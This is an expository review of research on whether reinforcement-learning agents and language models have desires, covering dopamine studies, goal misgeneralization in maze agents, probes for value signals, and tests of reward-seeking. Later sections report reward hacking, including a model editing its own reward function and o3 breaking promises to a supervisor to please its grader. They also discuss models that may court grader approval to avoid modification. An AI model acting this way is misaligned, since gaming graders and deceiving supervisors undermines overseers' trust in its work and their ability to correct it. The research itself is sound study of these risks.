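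In a second task, odors signaled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% odor and 9 had significantly pessimistic ones. In the first task, neurons that responded relatively strongly to good surprises switched from a dip in firing to a burst at larger amounts of water, as the rule with unequal step sizes predicts. The researchers used the switching points and response strengths together to reconstruct roughly how likely each amount was.

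A mouse with pessimistic neurons isn't necessarily cautious. Dabney and colleagues found no relationship between a neuron's optimism and how much the mouse licked in anticipation. When an agent learns a single value, unequal step sizes for good and bad surprises make it cautious, but a population of optimistic and pessimistic values gives it an accurate record of what might happen. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar range of predictions in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, where neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

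Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, studied the striatum, the main target of these dopamine neurons. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, some odors signaled to thirsty mice that they would get exactly 4 microliters of water, and others signaled an even chance of 2 or 6. The mice licked equally for both, but recordings from almost 14,000 neurons in 12 mice showed different patterns of activity for fixed and variable rewards, and similar patterns for different odors that predicted the same rewards. When the researchers destroyed many of the dopamine inputs on one side of the brain before training, neurons on that side still distinguished reward from no reward but separated fixed from variable rewards less well.

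D1 neurons seemed mainly to represent the upper end of the reward distribution, and D2 neurons the lower end. When Lowet and colleagues used light to activate or silence each class, the changes in licking best fit models that averaged across all the optimistic and pessimistic predictions. In this task, the mice resembled C51, which stores a whole distribution but acts on its average. But licking is not a choice between gambles, and Lowet and colleagues suggest that risk-sensitive behavior might depend mainly on one class of neurons. If so, giving D2 neurons more influence could make an animal more cautious without changing its rewards or predictions, which is close to what Buchak describes.

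The details of the code are less certain than its existence. A quantile version fit the licking data about as well as the version Lowet and colleagues favor. They also acknowledge that other researchers explain the dopamine findings without any distribution of values.

If the findings hold up, they complicate theories that define desire by a learning signal. The same 5 microliters of water set off a positive signal in some neurons and a negative one in others. A defender of Schroeder's reward theory therefore can't conclude that a mouse wanted that amount just because it triggered a positive signal, but can appeal to the neurons' combined response. Pober, who identifies desire with expected reward, needs a similar step. The mouse has many expectations about the same odor, so on this view how much it wants the water depends on how its brain combines them.

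## What maze agents pursue once reward is gone

An agent that stores predictions of return, however many, uses them when it chooses, but many trained agents have no such predictions. For example, an actor running without its critic, a reward function or further learning still pursues some things and ignores others.

### What reward does to a policy

Policy-gradient methods train an actor by adjusting its parameters, θ, directly. In the simplest version, known as REINFORCE, the agent finishes a run and then makes this change for each action a that it took in a state s:

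θ ← θ + αG ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more likely. The return that followed, G, determines how far the parameters move.

Suppose the corridor agent has one parameter, θ, at the start, and steps forward with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). When θ is 0, it steps forward half the time, and the gradient of that step's log-probability is 0.5. If the learning rate α is 0.5 and the return is 0.9, a forward step raises θ to 0.225 and the probability to 56%. If the food were worth twice as much, the probability would rise to 61%. Only the parameter survives training, and it contains no record of food or reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular refinement, adds a critic and limits the size of each update, but reward still affects the agent only through the updates.

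*Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares training with reward to repeatedly asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only the ones that do. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a treat.

### Whether a trained policy aims at reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concluded that such agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can have only one. For example, it would give up pizza to get the reward.

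Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that got the trash there, such as recognizing trash and gripping it. Later the robot learns what the button does. On Turner's account, nothing has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses. A robot that steers toward tidy rooms can also foresee that pressing its own button would make it stop tidying, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

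Turner also argues that reward isn't a utility function, because a utility function ranks outcomes, whereas reward "chisels" habits of thought into a network. He thus rejects the reward half of the reward–desire mapping, at least for trained policies. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, so his argument doesn't cover planners that score possible futures with a reward predictor.

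If the corridor's actor never pulls the lever that makes the reward channel read 1, no update can favor pulling it. If it pulls the lever by accident, the update makes another pull more likely, and after enough pulls the agent prefers the lever to food. It is then a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, even if it has no concept of reward. Turner advises keeping such a lever away from an agent until it can foresee what pulling it would do.

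Others object that training selects for reward. Paul Christiano argued in the comments on Turner's essay that once a system understands the world well, it will perform better by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favor doing so. Turner had already answered a simpler version of this argument: evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about other things. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. Christiano replied that this argument works only if reward and task completion always coincide during training. That seems right, and they diverge wherever an agent can score better by guessing what its human raters will like.

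*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the disagreement less stark by describing three kinds of agent that could earn the most reward: one that wants reward, one that wants it only to survive training and pursue something else later, and one with a collection of narrow motives that happen to suit the training tasks. Selection alone doesn't favor any one of them. But an agent with narrow motives does worse on unfamiliar tasks, so more varied training should favor more general motives.

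The dispute also conflates the aim of the training algorithm with the aim of the policy it produces. Suppose a model-free algorithm trains a network on two levers, only one of which pays, and the paying lever sometimes changes. A network with no information about its past rewards will keep pulling the old lever after a change. A network with memory that receives each reward as an input can learn to switch after a few failures, and it will keep doing so after its parameters are frozen. The same kind of training produced both networks, but only the second tracks reward. Even so, it may be using reward only as information, like Cohen's agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another.

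By 2025, many people thought that "reward hacking" by language models had refuted Turner's argument. Turner replied that the term covers both finding an unintended solution to a task, such as writing a test's expected answers into the code, and pursuing the reward signal itself, such as by overwriting the reward function. The second is very rare. When Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude toward editing its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner also conceded that the 2022 essay had overlooked that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the outset.

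Turner also noted that nobody had a reliable way to test for models that choose actions for the reward they bring, but do not tamper with that reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since devised one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

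The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So beliefs about reward can guide a trained model, and more reinforcement learning can strengthen their influence. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

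An agent that starts from random parameters and sees only pictures of mazes is closer to the case Turner first considered. It has no prior concept of reward, so what it pursues must have another source.

### Coins, corners and keys

In the best-known early experiments, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the game CoinRun, rewarding them only for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. They trained other agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, an idea that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces to Evan Hubinger. When the researchers moved the cheese, those agents still went to the corner.

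Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in a new setting but acts as if it had a different reward function. This differs from the case of the boat that circled a lagoon for points, because the boat was still earning a high reward and these agents were not. Varied training helps, and placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level.

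In a third experiment, agents got a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so a key was always worth having. When Langosco and colleagues tested them with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. On the reward–desire mapping, the agents should have had only a derived desire for keys, and lost it once there were no chests left to open with them.

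The learned values didn't explain the behavior either. In CoinRun, the reward was for the coin, but the critic's value estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor that sought the critic's highest value would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but all 114 times an agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

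### Choosing between two objects

Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences much more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents saw images of 8 × 8 mazes, each containing an object with a color (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the run, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1.

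The researchers trained one agent with PPO on each of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They left out blue objects because the network receives colors as separate channels, so blue would have duplicated the results for red. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all.

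Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new color, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 runs with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Training did not require these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks each object, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human choices. Under this formula, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent picked more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This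 is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 trained with an unrewarded "distractor" object in some mazes.

Shape generally mattered more than color. Crosses had the most influence and black, the color of the maze walls, had the least. An agent that had trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, though one that had trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had instead found a preference for color. Their agents learned to reach a yellow line and then, given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, chose the gem 89% of the time. Which feature an agent pursues evidently depends on the features involved and perhaps on the network.

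Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned a weaker preference for the new feature than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Byrnes's "finders keepers" principle predicts something similar, since the agent could already earn the reward by pursuing red.

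### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten hidden numbers, w. An object's features form another list, φ, with a 1 for each feature it has. Its value is

v(φ) = φ · Sw

S is a matrix that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. In a maze with only the goal, the model agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−v). Simulated training changes w to increase

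p + τh(p)

where h(p) is largest when p is one half. The number τ therefore keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The slope of this sum is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

so training stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and a success rate of 81%. By then, the value of any other object φ′ has changed by

[1/τ − v(φ)] × (φ′ · Kφ) / (φ · Kφ), where K = SSᵀ

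The bracketed term is how much value the goal still lacked when the stage began. The fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal.

In the fitted K, the entries for red, diamond and cross are about 4.5, 3.5 and 8.9. If we ignore the smaller entries linking different features and start every value at 0, the model gives:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
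| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

In the third row, red is already worth 0.81 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only another 0.63, part of which goes to red. The diamond keeps its value because no diamond appears in the second stage. Afterward, a red diamond is worth 1.64 and a red cross 1.43. This simplified agent would choose its old goal over its current one 55% of the time.

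The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. It identified the more popular object from an agent's training history alone in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% after Brown and Young removed runs that reached neither object. A version that ignored the first stage did much worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order matters less overall than it might appear from the table. All the agents used the same method and type of network in similar mazes, with one random seed each, so it is unclear how well the fitted numbers would apply to other agents.

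### Plans in an agent without a model

An actor can have coherent preferences without foresight, since it might just react to each picture. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that at least one model-free agent plans ahead. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Its network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

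The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's internal activity. For each square, the probes could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes dropped an unworkable route for a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps.

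They also changed the agent's plans in puzzles with a short and a long route, by adding the probes' directions to its activity to mark the short route as unused. Doing this in the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

"Model-free" describes how an agent was built and doesn't rule out planning. The Sokoban agent seems to choose a push partly because of where the push leads, which is how a derived desire should work. But Bush and colleagues looked for plans and didn't investigate what makes a finished plan attractive to the agent. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes from examples of it revising them, and these examples don't show that it predicts reward. The agent may just treat boxes on targets as the place where plans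 end.

### Ends, traces or a summary

Brown and Young's agents sometimes favored objects that had never brought them a reward. No agent met a filled circle in training, yet the fitted model gives circles extra value for agents that trained on diamonds and less for agents that trained on crosses. For example, an agent that trained only on diamonds might travel through a maze to reach a circle.

If the agent's preferences are its final ends, then it wants the circle for its own sake, and reward is only part of how it came to want it. People also acquire tastes for things they were never rewarded for. But the agent may instead want diamonds and mistake the circle for one, which is quite plausible because each object is only 16 pixels wide. Researchers could test this by training the network to tell the two shapes apart without rewarding it for reaching either. The agent should then stop pursuing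 the circle if it had mistaken it for a diamond, but might continue if it wants the circle itself.

The preferences could instead be traces of past reward, like the cached value that sends the corridor agent toward spoiled food. The preference for blue diamonds after training on red crosses looks much like this. In the second stage, the agent never had the experience of reaching a blue diamond and getting no reward, so nothing corrected the old preference. On this view, the agent's preference for the circle is carried over from diamonds and is not a desire of any kind. Schroeder's reward theory also denies that a frozen policy has intrinsic desires. It would be hard to settle the matter by resuming training until the preference faded, because policy-gradient training can wear away an agent's ends as easily as its outdated habits.

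A more modest reading is that a score only summarizes what an agent tends to do. *The behavioral selection model* uses "motivation" in this way, to predict decisions without implying anything about the mechanism inside. On this reading, the circle's high score means that the agent often goes to circles. It may want them, mistake them for something else or have a leftover habit.

Brown and Young's results support nothing beyond this third reading. Each run ended at the first object, so no agent could pursue one object as a means to another, and the mazes could not separate means from ends. A maze in which touching a circle opened the way to a diamond would separate them better. An agent that pursued circles only as a means should ignore a circle when the diamond was already within reach, though the agents that collected useless keys suggest that some would still go to the circle. Probes like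 those of Bush and colleagues could then show whether the agent's plan ended at the circle or continued to the diamond.

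## Signals of value inside language models

Several teams have looked for internal signals of reward or value in language models, using methods similar to the probes that revealed the Sokoban agent's plans.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Companies then train it with reward, which may come from a model that predicts raters' choices or from a program that checks math answers. Some training methods use a critic. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), for instance, trains a model on text-based tasks with PPO and a discount of 1. The critic's value for a situation is then the probability that the model will eventually succeed.

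A popular alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so in the simplest version the correct answer scores 0.75 and each of the others scores −0.25. Training makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the others less likely. The model doesn't receive the reward as input, as Turner stressed. Nothing in the method estimates how promising a half-written answer is, so if the trained model contains such an estimate, the method did not build it in.

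### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found estimates of value inside language models. A model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, which they call neurons. They trained a probe to read this list and predict whether the model's final answer would be correct. The probe learned by temporal differences, so its estimate at each token moved toward its estimate at the next. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. Its predictions stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the neurons, and the researchers named the remaining ones "value neurons".

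The probe's accuracy is how often it ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, so guessing would give 50%. Before the model had written anything, accuracy averaged 67% across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 62%, so some of this early signal may just reflect how hard the question looks. By the end of a response, the probe's accuracy was mostly above 80%.

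To look for prediction errors, the researchers divided responses into paragraphs. At each break, they had the model finish the response several times and counted how often it succeeded. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, the error is 0.5, ignoring discounting. They then trained a second probe to predict the larger errors, again from a small share of the neurons. The activity of one of these "dopamine neurons" peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. Using this probe to choose among four continuations at each break gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on math problems, compared with 66.1% for random choices.

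The name "dopamine neurons" suggests that these neurons drive learning, as dopamine errors do in animals, but the language model's parameters stayed fixed while it wrote. The researchers did all the temporal-difference calculations with their own tools. Good performance also doesn't guarantee that a model stores value. Xu and colleagues suggest that a capable policy may contain information about value because, in an ideal agent that keeps its choices somewhat random, the policy reflects each action's advantage. But Cao and colleagues showed that the same policy is compatible with any values.

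When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, one model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one layer, zeroing value neurons cut the score on grade-school math from 93.0% to 52.8% but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than four points. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity. Zeroing neurons chosen by a standard pruning method, without regard to reward, cut accuracy by 27 points in one layer.

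If the result holds up, it shows that the model can't reason well without these neurons, but not that they make it want correct answers. An expectation of success is more like a belief than a desire, since a student can expect to fail an exam without caring. And a model that can no longer solve problems may still be trying to solve them.

### Confidence without preference

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, come closer to testing for preference. They used 300 invented conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only "+1" or "−1". They took the first paragraph after the assistant had worked out the rule, averaged the activity of the model Qwen3-8B over the text after the dash, and subtracted its average over the text before it. The result is a direction in the model's activity. Researchers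 can measure this direction in new text, or "steer" the model by adding it to the activity to see what changes.

Steering toward high value made the model backtrack less in math problems and write fewer comments in its code. Steering toward low value had the opposite effects. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from a list. The copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27% before training. That word scored highest on the value axis in 36% of trials, up from 21%.

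Yet when Jiang and colleagues raised an option's value within the user's prompt, the original model did not pick that option more often. Steering along a different direction, found by comparing paragraphs written before and after the user's first approval, did raise the rate at which the model picked an option, from 37.7% to 44.1%. They conclude that the value axis tracks the assistant's confidence in what it is already doing, while the other direction represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to please the user.

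So the signal that most resembles a value function is not the one that swayed choices between options. Here, a model could be confident in its current course without that confidence making any option more attractive, whereas the reward–desire mapping implies that a higher value would.

### Rewarded and punished moves

Both of these studies use tasks that already have meaning for the model, because its training data includes a great deal about mathematics and pleasing people. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to remove such associations by training models in a text maze whose tiles were emoji with no obvious good or bad meaning. Moving onto one emoji brought a reward, moving onto another brought a punishment, and ordinary steps brought a small penalty. Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?*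 that the researchers call the rewarded tile Gold and the punished one Mold, though the models never saw those words.

Han and colleagues averaged a trained model's activity on runs that ended on Gold and subtracted its average activity on other runs. They did the same for Mold. The two resulting directions were weakly opposed on average, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.21 across layers, where 1 means identical directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. They were nearly opposite in one late layer, where the similarity reached −0.947.

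Steering along these directions also changed the model's behavior on tasks unrelated to the maze. With the Mold direction added, a model described itself more negatively, refused more requests, was less confident in its answers and fell into loops of self-correction. The Gold direction had the opposite effects. Both directions had the same effects in models that had never trained on the maze, so maze training seems to have linked the two emoji to something already present in the model. Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis, a representation of "how well or badly the system is doing, relative to its goals", but they don't claim that the model experiences anything.

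The effects also largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples, replaced reward. Training without reward can therefore also recruit the axis, and finding the axis in a model is not evidence that the model wants reward.

### Reading a signal, pushing it and removing it

Researchers should distinguish between decoding value from an internal signal, raising the signal to steer the agent, and holding it constant, because the results support different conclusions. Suppose a trained actor in the corridor contains a number that is higher at the door than at the start. An observer can decode value from this number even if nothing else in the network uses it. Raising it may steer the agent forward even if the agent normally relies on something else. But if the agent stops preferring to go forward when researchers hold the number constant, its choice normally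 depended on that number.

A desire has to help produce the choices it explains, so natural dependence matters most here. It isn't enough to identify a desire, because choices also depend on beliefs. For example, an agent's representation of its location is a belief, and holding it constant would disrupt the agent's walking.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, ran all three tests on one direction. Their model makes 15 moves in an 11 × 11 text maze, and at some point a wind carries it to a tile worth 15 points or to one that costs 15. It can't avoid the wind. In half the runs, a message three steps earlier tells it which tile the wind will take it to. The researchers subtracted the model's average activity after bad winds from its average after good ones. They tested the model Qwen3-4B in this way before and after maze training with Han and colleagues' setup,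 which uses a version of GRPO:

| Test | Before maze training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding: the direction's added share in predicting remaining return | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Steering: moves changed by a push as large as a bad announcement causes | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Dependence: fall in the announcement's effect on choice when the direction is removed | 2% | 19% |

Remaining return is the reward still to come, which the researchers could calculate from the rules of the maze. After training, a prediction based on the direction and other information, such as the model's position, explained 26% of the variation in remaining return. The direction's share of that 26% was 0.38, or about 10 percentage points. In a second training run with a smaller batch size and a different schedule, the share was only 0.09, so the increase depends heavily on how training is done.

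For the dependence test, the researchers compared the probabilities of the four possible moves after a good announcement and after a bad one. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the difference was 0.239 before training and 0.113 after it. Removing the direction at three layers reduced these figures by 0.004 and 0.022. Training therefore reduced the announcement's overall effect but increased the share that depended on the direction. After training, about four-fifths of the effect still did not depend on the direction at the layers tested.

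After training, steering the model along the direction had less effect, probably in part because its moves had become more predictable, but the model relied on the direction more. An experimenter who only steered the model before training would have found that the direction could be used to control it, and might have mistaken the direction for the mechanism behind the model's response to the announcement.

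### When the same outcome reads differently

Li and colleagues also asked whether the direction measures how good the outcome was, in which case it should work however the model learns of the outcome. A direction fitted when the model read its score change as a number kept at least 87% of its above-chance accuracy when the model read the change in words instead.

The announcement made a large difference. In another test, the model always received its score change as a number after the wind, whether or not the wind had been announced. Across four models without maze training and one with it, a direction fitted on announced winds kept only 24% to 55% of its above-chance accuracy on unannounced ones. Maze training raised the figure for Qwen3-4B from 24% to 40%, so it weakened the dependence on history but did not remove it.

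The researchers also edited old transcripts, swapping the good announcement for the bad one and leaving everything else unchanged. The gap between good and bad outcomes slightly reversed. A prediction error should instead rise when a good outcome follows a bad forecast. But these transcripts gave only the coordinates where the model landed, so the announcement may have been its best evidence about what had happened. The direction could then be tracking the model's belief about the outcome.

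The signal could still be connected with desire, because people's reactions to an outcome also depend on what they expected, and Pober identifies desire with expected reward. But the wind was unavoidable, so the experiment couldn't show whether the signal would lead the model to act to reach the good tile or escape the bad one.

### Preference, judgment or role-play

Williams reviews the axis found by Han and colleagues, along with two other studies of apparent feelings in language models. He asks whether models have functional valence, meaning states that play the part pleasure and displeasure play in people, felt or not. Williams concludes that current evidence doesn't establish this, because at least three other interpretations remain open.

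The signals could be preferences, which motivate a model to pursue some outcomes without being anything like pleasure. They could be judgments of value, like the belief that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000. Or they could be part of role-play, as an actor keeps track of a character's pain without being hurt. In one of the other studies, Anthropic researchers found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model used the same ones for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. This is what one would expect if the directions represent what some character feels.

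Williams also argues that estimating progress toward a goal is different from valence. A calm chess player can follow how the game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure, and people often get more anxious as they near something they want. Reward in the maze changes the model's parameters from outside, so the model can learn without representing reward. Nobody has shown that the welfare axis updates the model's policy as the dopamine signal is thought to do in animals.

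A value signal inside a language model could be a preference, a judgment or part of role-play, and each bears differently on whether the model has final ends. If the signal is a preference, it is what someone looking for desires hopes to find. If it is a judgment, the model may judge something good without wanting it. If it is part of role-play, it is unclear whose desire it reflects. Some philosophers hold that a model's mental states belong to the characters it produces. On that view, the assistant character might have final ends even if the underlying network has none.

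The best evidence for preference that Williams describes comes from Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers. Steering along it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down, a test the value axis failed. But removing the direction left the model's natural choices almost unchanged, so it fails the test of dependence, as did the direction in Li and colleagues' model before maze training. Steering also did not work in a larger model, and the direction varied with the character the model was playing.

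### Whether a measure of progress can be an end

Han and colleagues define functional welfare relative to a system's goals, and *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* uses much the same definition. By that definition, a high reading of functional welfare can't be the model's only final end. In the corridor, a gauge of progress should read higher at the door than at the start because the agent is trying to reach the food. If the agent's only goal were a high reading, no reading would be more accurate than another.

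The signal is also too general to specify a particular goal. The welfare axis responds both to Gold in the maze and to correct answers in tests of knowledge, so something else has to supply the goal. The user's hidden rule supplied it in Jiang and colleagues' conversations, and training supplied it in the maze. Agents with successor features have a similar division when they take a task's reward weights as an input. Researchers can read those weights, but a language model's goals may be spread across its prompt and its parameters.

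A high reading could still be one of a model's ends. Some people want to do well and also want to feel that they are doing well, and the second desire can make them avoid bad news. Someone could even argue that a model pursues every task as a means to a high reading, as some philosophers have held that people pursue everything for pleasure.

An experiment could test this by giving a model a tool that raises the signal without helping with the task. A model whose goal is a correct answer would have no reason to use the tool, since a falsely high signal would hide its mistakes. A model whose goal is a high signal would use it and might abandon the task. Williams notes that none of the three main studies tested for anything like this. The steering results don't settle the matter either. A model corrects itself less when its signal is artificially raised, but this could be because a high signal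 is its goal or because it treats the signal as evidence that its answer is going well.

### The task or the grader's approval

A more practical question is whether models pursue their tasks or the approval of whatever grades them. In ordinary training, the same behavior usually serves both. In the best experiment so far, by Højmark and colleagues, late versions of OpenAI's o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what they had learned the grader rewards.

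The experiment resembles devaluation, except that it changed what the model believed would earn approval, not how much the model wanted an outcome. In the late version, finishing the task behaved like a derived desire, because the model mostly gave it up once it believed the grader preferred honesty. The model had received no new reward for keeping promises, so habit doesn't explain the change.

A model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to help users rather than to please graders. To rule this out, the researchers always taught models that two parties had opposite preferences. They checked the method by training three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right party, but in three of four sets of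 tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

They then applied it to harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in o3's training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law, though the increase was clear in some tests and doubtful in others. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to everyone's wishes.

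Training a model to cheat on tests had a larger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, reversing the grader's preference between two ways of writing a list changed how often the model used each by 33 percentage points on average. The change was 86 points in a version trained to exploit its tests. In Kimi K2.5, such training raised the change from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. Jiang and colleagues measured their value axis in a model that had learned to recognize evaluations by the name of a fictional testing company. Prompts that mentioned the company scored higher on the axis than ordinary prompts, but only after the model had learned about the company. The model may associate evaluation with reward, or it may just represent more clearly what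 counts as success in an evaluation.

If a model wanted the grader's approval only to avoid modification, it would have no reason to seek that approval once the grader could no longer affect anything the model cared about. Researchers could test this by teaching one copy of a model that its scores decide how developers will change it, and another copy that a program deletes the scores before anyone reads them. If both copies still side with the grader, approval is a better candidate for a final end. However, the copies might instead be acting on a habit from training that no longer depends on its consequences, like an overtrained rat's lever pressing.
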